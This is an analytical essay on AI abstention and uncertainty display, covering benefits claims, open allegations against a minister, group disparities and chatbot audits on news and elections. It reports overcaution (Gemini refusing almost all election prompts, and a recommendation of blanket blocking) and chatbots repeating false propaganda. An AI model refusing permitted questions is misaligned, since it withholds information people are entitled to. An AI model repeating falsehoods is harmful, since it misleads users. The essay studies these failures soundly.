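### Does stated uncertainty help?

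*Human Trust in AI Search* also tested highlighting that showed how confident the system was in its statements. The highlighting made people less willing to trust and share the results, whether it showed high or low confidence. This is a problem for the probability design, because people seem to have reacted more to the display itself than to the level of confidence it showed.

Wording has worked better than highlighting in some experiments. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated how accurate a model's answers were when they read its default explanations. Rewriting the explanations to match the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap. Longer explanations also made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it may be best to keep a status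 report short.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment with 404 participants, who answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Further analysis suggested that this was because fewer people followed the engine's wrong answers. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

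Participants discounted what followed a hedge, which is some evidence against the view that a hedge works as a verdict. But many still followed wrong answers after a hedge. The participants also had a reason to be careful, because they were trying to get their own answers right. Someone reading about a minister loses nothing by believing the worst, so the medical result may not apply to that reader.

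Highlighting can also help when it marks a particular error. Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) asked people to use an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong information to research and compare products. Colour-coding the doubtful parts made people substantially more likely to spot the errors and improved their decisions. Here too, people had a decision to make and a reason to pay attention.

### Will people accept a system that often abstains?

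The system gave an answer in all these experiments, so they don't show how people react to one that often gives none. Indirect evidence suggests that people would be impatient with it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) found that the human preference ratings developers use to train models are biased against texts that express uncertainty. In March 2026, OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reflected user feedback and reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing".

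Many of those caveats were probably useless, and removing them makes the remaining ones easier to notice. But raters who dislike "I'm not sure" will reward a model for leaving it out even when it is true. A developer who wants a model to keep returning Undetermined on accusations probably has to protect that behaviour from the developer's own preference training, for example by enforcing it outside the model.

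People may also accept abstention more readily when the system gives a reason. A citizen who repeatedly reads "I can't answer that" may switch to a less careful chatbot, whereas one who is told each time which record is missing still learns something. Researchers could test this by giving people systems that abstain equally often, with and without reasons, and seeing which ones they keep using.

### Where the status goes and what goes with it

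OpenAI lets a model put a qualifier either near the uncertain part of a response or at the end. When the uncertain part is an accusation, the qualifier should come first, because some readers will stop before the end and others will copy only the first paragraph. In a long report on a minister, each open claim needs its own qualifier, since a single one at the top would also cast doubt on the claims that the records establish.

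The sentence itself should also make clear that the question is open. "The records don't show whether the minister took bribes" keeps its meaning when somebody quotes it or a voice assistant reads it aloud. A grey badge next to "Did the minister take bribes?" disappears when somebody copies the text.

Partial answers are useful but can suggest things that haven't been established. The fourth sample reply at the start of this section mentions €40,000 from an oil company straight after the minister's name, so many readers will conclude that he took the money, although nothing yet connects him with the trust. Jülich requires the facts in a partial answer to have certificates too, but a selection of certified facts can still mislead. A stricter reply would leave the payment out until some record linked the trust to the minister, and would give facts in his favour the same prominence as facts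 against him.

The same applies to what would change the status. If the chatbot names only documents that could prove guilt, it will sound as if it expects to find guilt. It should add that the registration might show that the trust belongs to someone else, which would remove this ground for suspicion. It should also give the date of its search and the sources it covered, so a reader six months later knows to ask again.

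A question about a named person may stay open for years, and people may start to take that as a sign of guilt. Jülich thinks a disclaimer isn't enough and wants the system to explain why the question is still open. A chatbot could say that a "no" would require ruling out every possible bribe, and that few honest ministers could pass that test.

When a system passes an open case to a human reviewer, designers have to decide whether to show the system's best guess. Bondi and colleagues (2022) tested this with images from wildlife conservation in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. People judged the images more accurately when they were told that the system had deferred to them but weren't shown its prediction. A hospital's software could likewise show a pathologist that it abstained on a tumour and why, but hide its guess ("malignant, 0.6") until she has recorded her own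 view.

Most people who ask a general chatbot about a minister have no reviewer to examine their case. The chatbot can still name the register or court office that would hold the missing record. It shouldn't suggest that somebody will look into the matter if nobody will.

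## Who bears the cost when a system withholds?

A chatbot can leave a bribery question open, but a public office usually has to act. Jülich imagines a benefits office that must decide a citizen's claim by a legal deadline even though its system has returned Undetermined. That status describes which answers the system is entitled to give, but it doesn't settle whether the office should pay. Somebody bears a cost whatever the office does.

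### A benefits claim with a deadline

Suppose a woman with a back injury claims €800 a month, and the rules require her to have worked for at least two years. Her employer has gone bankrupt and nobody can find its payroll records, so the system can't establish or refute that she worked long enough. Jülich names four things an office could do in such a case. The outcomes are illustrations:

| Action | What happens to the claimant | Who else is affected |
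|---|---|---|
| Delay | She has lived without €2,400 after three months, even if the office pays it later | The office keeps the money for now |
| Human review | It depends on what the reviewer can find out | The office pays for the reviewer's time |
| Legal presumption that a claim fails unless the claimant proves it | The office rejects her claim and she has to appeal | Taxpayers save money, rightly or wrongly |
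| Precautionary default of paying for now | She gets €800 a month, but may have to repay it | Taxpayers lose if she is ineligible and can't repay |

Human review helps only if the reviewer can do something the system couldn't, such as ask the tax authority for its records. Otherwise she has the same incomplete file and must still choose one of the other three actions.

If the office has 100 such claims and 70 of the claimants are eligible, a three-month delay withholds €168,000 from the eligible claimants. Paying everyone for three months gives €72,000 to people who aren't eligible. Paying looks better here, especially since a missed rent payment probably hurts a claimant more than losing the same sum hurts the office. If only 20 of the 100 were eligible, the case for paying would be much weaker.

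None of these actions, including paying the woman or rejecting her under a presumption, establishes whether she worked for two years. If the office rejects her, it should say this in its letter, or another agency may treat the rejection as a finding that she lied. Jülich draws a parallel with criminal trials, where the presumption of innocence governs how a court treats the accused, whatever status a system returns.

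The choice of action also affects the confidence threshold. Suppose that wrongly approving a claim wastes €9,600, a review costs €50 and settles the matter after three months, and a euro counts the same whoever loses it. Let p be the probability that the woman is eligible. Approving her claim at once has an expected cost of 9,600(1 − p). Leaving it open costs

- 2,400p + 50 if the office delays payment
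- 2,400(1 − p) + 50 if it pays her during the review.

The office should therefore approve at once if p is above about 0.80 in the first case, but only if p is above about 0.993 in the second. It can't choose a sensible threshold until it decides what happens to claims below it.

### Unequal effects on groups

Abstaining on uncertain cases usually improves a classifier's average accuracy. But *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) found that it can also widen the gaps in accuracy between groups. This can happen when a classifier has learned a shortcut that works for most people and fails for the rest.

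Suppose a hospital's software looks for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Most of the training images that showed fluid also showed a drainage tube, so the software has partly learned to look for the tube. It will often miss fluid in patients who don't have a tube yet. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Patients | Right, if the software always answers | Answers above the threshold | Right, among those answers |
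|---|---|---|---|
| 900 who fit the shortcut | 810 (90%) | 700 | 665 (95%) |
| 100 who don't | 40 (40%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| All 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 750 | 680 (91%) |

The threshold widens the gap between the groups from 50 percentage points to 65, but the hospital may think it is working well because average accuracy rises from 85% to 91%. For the smaller group, the shortcut makes the software's confidence highest when it is wrong. The 35 confident errors in that group never reach a radiologist because the software sends on only the cases where its confidence is low.

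*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, explains that a model's accuracy when it never abstains strongly indicates how large the gap between groups will be. Jones and colleagues found that abstention can work well if that accuracy is equal across groups. One way to bring the groups closer to equal accuracy is to train the model to reduce the error rate of the group it serves worst, instead of the average error rate. A hospital should at least compare the model's accuracy across groups before it adds a threshold for abstaining.

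Recent audits of chatbots have found large gaps in accuracy between languages. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC reporting. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other five languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often relied on English sources that gave different details. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models how to vote in ten US states. They found that 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones.

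Neither audit tested a threshold. But if a chatbot has trouble finding Hindi sources, an evidence threshold would probably leave more of Hindi speakers' questions unanswered, though they would also get fewer wrong answers.

Abstention can be unfair even when the answers are equally accurate for everyone. Suppose a benefits system never gives a wrong answer, but returns Undetermined for 5% of permanent employees and 40% of seasonal workers, whose many short jobs leave incomplete records. If each undetermined claim is delayed by three months, seasonal workers are eight times as likely to wait. Jülich wants operators to track these rates by group and guarantee a timely route to review. Accepting weaker evidence from seasonal workers would shorten the wait but cause more errors. It would be better for the office to obtain the missing tax records itself and pay people in the meantime.

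### Allegations that stay open

When a system withholds an answer about someone accused of a crime, that person may remain under suspicion. Whether that suspicion is reasonable depends on how often the system also withholds answers about honest people.

Suppose that 30 of 100 accused ministers took bribes. A system proves the charge against 6 of the 30 and clears 7 of the 70 honest ministers. That leaves 87 ministers with open cases, of whom 24, or 28%, are guilty. A minister whose case stays open is then slightly less likely to be guilty than he was at the start. But if honest ministers could easily clear themselves and 49 of them did, 24 of the remaining 45 would be guilty, or 53%. An honest minister who had lost his bank records would then look much more likely to be guilty than he did at the start.

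This supports Jülich's proposal that a system should rule on specific allegations as well as the general one. A "no" to a specific allegation clears the minister of something definite. The general question stays open, but it would for almost any minister, so readers learn little about him from that. A chatbot could make this clear by adding how many other ministers have the same status.

An operator could stop the accused man's enemies from producing endless new allegations by requiring some published ground before the system considers one. Jülich would also have the contract state who may ask for a case to be re-examined, what they may challenge and how a successful challenge changes the status. The accused should clearly be one of those people, even though the chatbot is talking to someone else.

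### How to lower an abstention rate without settling anything

Operators may want their systems to look decisive. Suppose the benefits system returns Undetermined on 300 of 1,000 claims, and the office wants a lower rate:

| What the office does | New rate | Effect on claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Obtains tax records that settle 200 open claims | 10% | 200 people get a properly supported answer |
| Declares 200 open claims from self-employed people out of scope | 12.5% (100 of 800) | 200 people get no answer |
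| Accepts unsigned letters from employers, which settles 200 claims | 10% | 200 people get an answer on weaker grounds |
| Cuts the required work from 24 months to 20, when records show that 200 claimants worked for 20 to 30 months | 10% | 200 people qualify under a different rule |

The last change may be proper if a legislature makes it, but it isn't an improvement in the system. An office that wants to save money can also push the rate up. It can demand documents that few claimants have, delay the open claims and blame the software. Jülich calls this kind of evasion "responsibility-laundering".

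A rate of 10% therefore means little by itself. The office would also have to publish how many claims it excluded, what evidence it accepted, its numerical thresholds, its limits on searching, and the date and version of the system. Claimants would need to know how long cases stay open and how many answers turn out to be wrong. The outside auditors that Jülich proposes could run the old and new systems on the same claims, which would quickly reveal a change of scope.

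Researchers face a similar problem when they compare models. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) left models out of some comparisons because they declined to give percentages or gave them in an unusable form. It warns that the remaining models may be unusually willing to make confident forecasts. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by European public broadcasters and partners elsewhere, also excluded refusals from the answers it rated. This had little effect because the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. If one assistant had refused the hardest third, excluding those refusals would have made its error rate look much too low.

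### Too many answers or too few?

Audits that count both false answers and non-answers show the tradeoff most clearly. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) tested ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. The last row below is what remains after subtracting the other two:

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
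| Repeated a false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which let chatbots answer more questions but also exposed them to unreliable sites. The shares of false answers and apparently good answers both rose. If each apparently good answer earns 1 point and each false answer loses L points, the average score was 0.51 − 0.18L in 2024 and 0.65 − 0.35L in 2025. The 2024 chatbots, which declined to answer more often, score higher if L is above about 0.82. Repeating propaganda surely does at least that much harm, so the change was probably for the worse on these questions.

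NewsGuard built its test around false claims, so its prompts differ from ordinary news questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that some prompts assumed the claim was true or tried to get around the models' safeguards. When chatbots didn't answer, some cited the date when their training data ended, which is abstention, while others declined to discuss sensitive topics, which is refusal.

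Newer chatbots have done better on a similar test. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They also failed less often than ordinary search engines. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant results on the first page repeated the false story. As in the benefits office, the harm from withholding depends on what happens next. A user who turns to a search engine because a chatbot declined to answer may be more likely to be misled than if it had answered.

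Subtle errors in a question are still a serious problem for models. Suzgun and colleagues changed facts in some of their news questions, as a user might by misremembering a story. Models that had answered 88% to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly got 19% to 70% of the altered ones right, and the worst model accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

*Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) penalized models both for claiming too much and for hedging when the evidence was clear. Three models were given passages about the positions of German and Dutch parties. In the German test, the average score, which also covered faithfulness and impartiality, was 97% when the passages were clear, 86% when the relevant passage was missing and 80% when the passages contradicted each other. The models' failures also varied with the party's name, so they may harm some parties more than others.

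A wrong answer about how to vote can keep someone from voting, and so can a refusal to answer. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 12% of the English answers were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. But refusing all such questions is a poor remedy. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that Google's Gemini answered only 2% of prompts about elections, and recommended strict blocking on such topics because ChatGPT answered more and made mistakes. In the later US audit, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 84% of the English questions about voting accurately and completely. The two studies used different questions, and the auditors reached Gemini through a developer interface that may lack the public app's filters, but a blanket refusal would now withhold a lot of useful information.

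Error rates on elections vary too much between audits to settle the matter. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries, though the rate had been 7% to 8% a few months earlier. Some of the Google responses contained no errors because they only listed links and didn't state facts such as deadlines.

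Google had switched from written summaries to those lists partway through the study. Before the change, 55.6% of its responses mentioned the state's official election website. Afterwards, none did. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but voters got no advice on which to trust.

ChatGPT did much better when voters asked for their nearest polling place. It didn't have their addresses, and it mentioned the state's election website in 88% of its replies, compared with only 34% for the other questions. When a chatbot's answer about a registration deadline is uncertain, it could likewise name the office that sets the date and link to its page.
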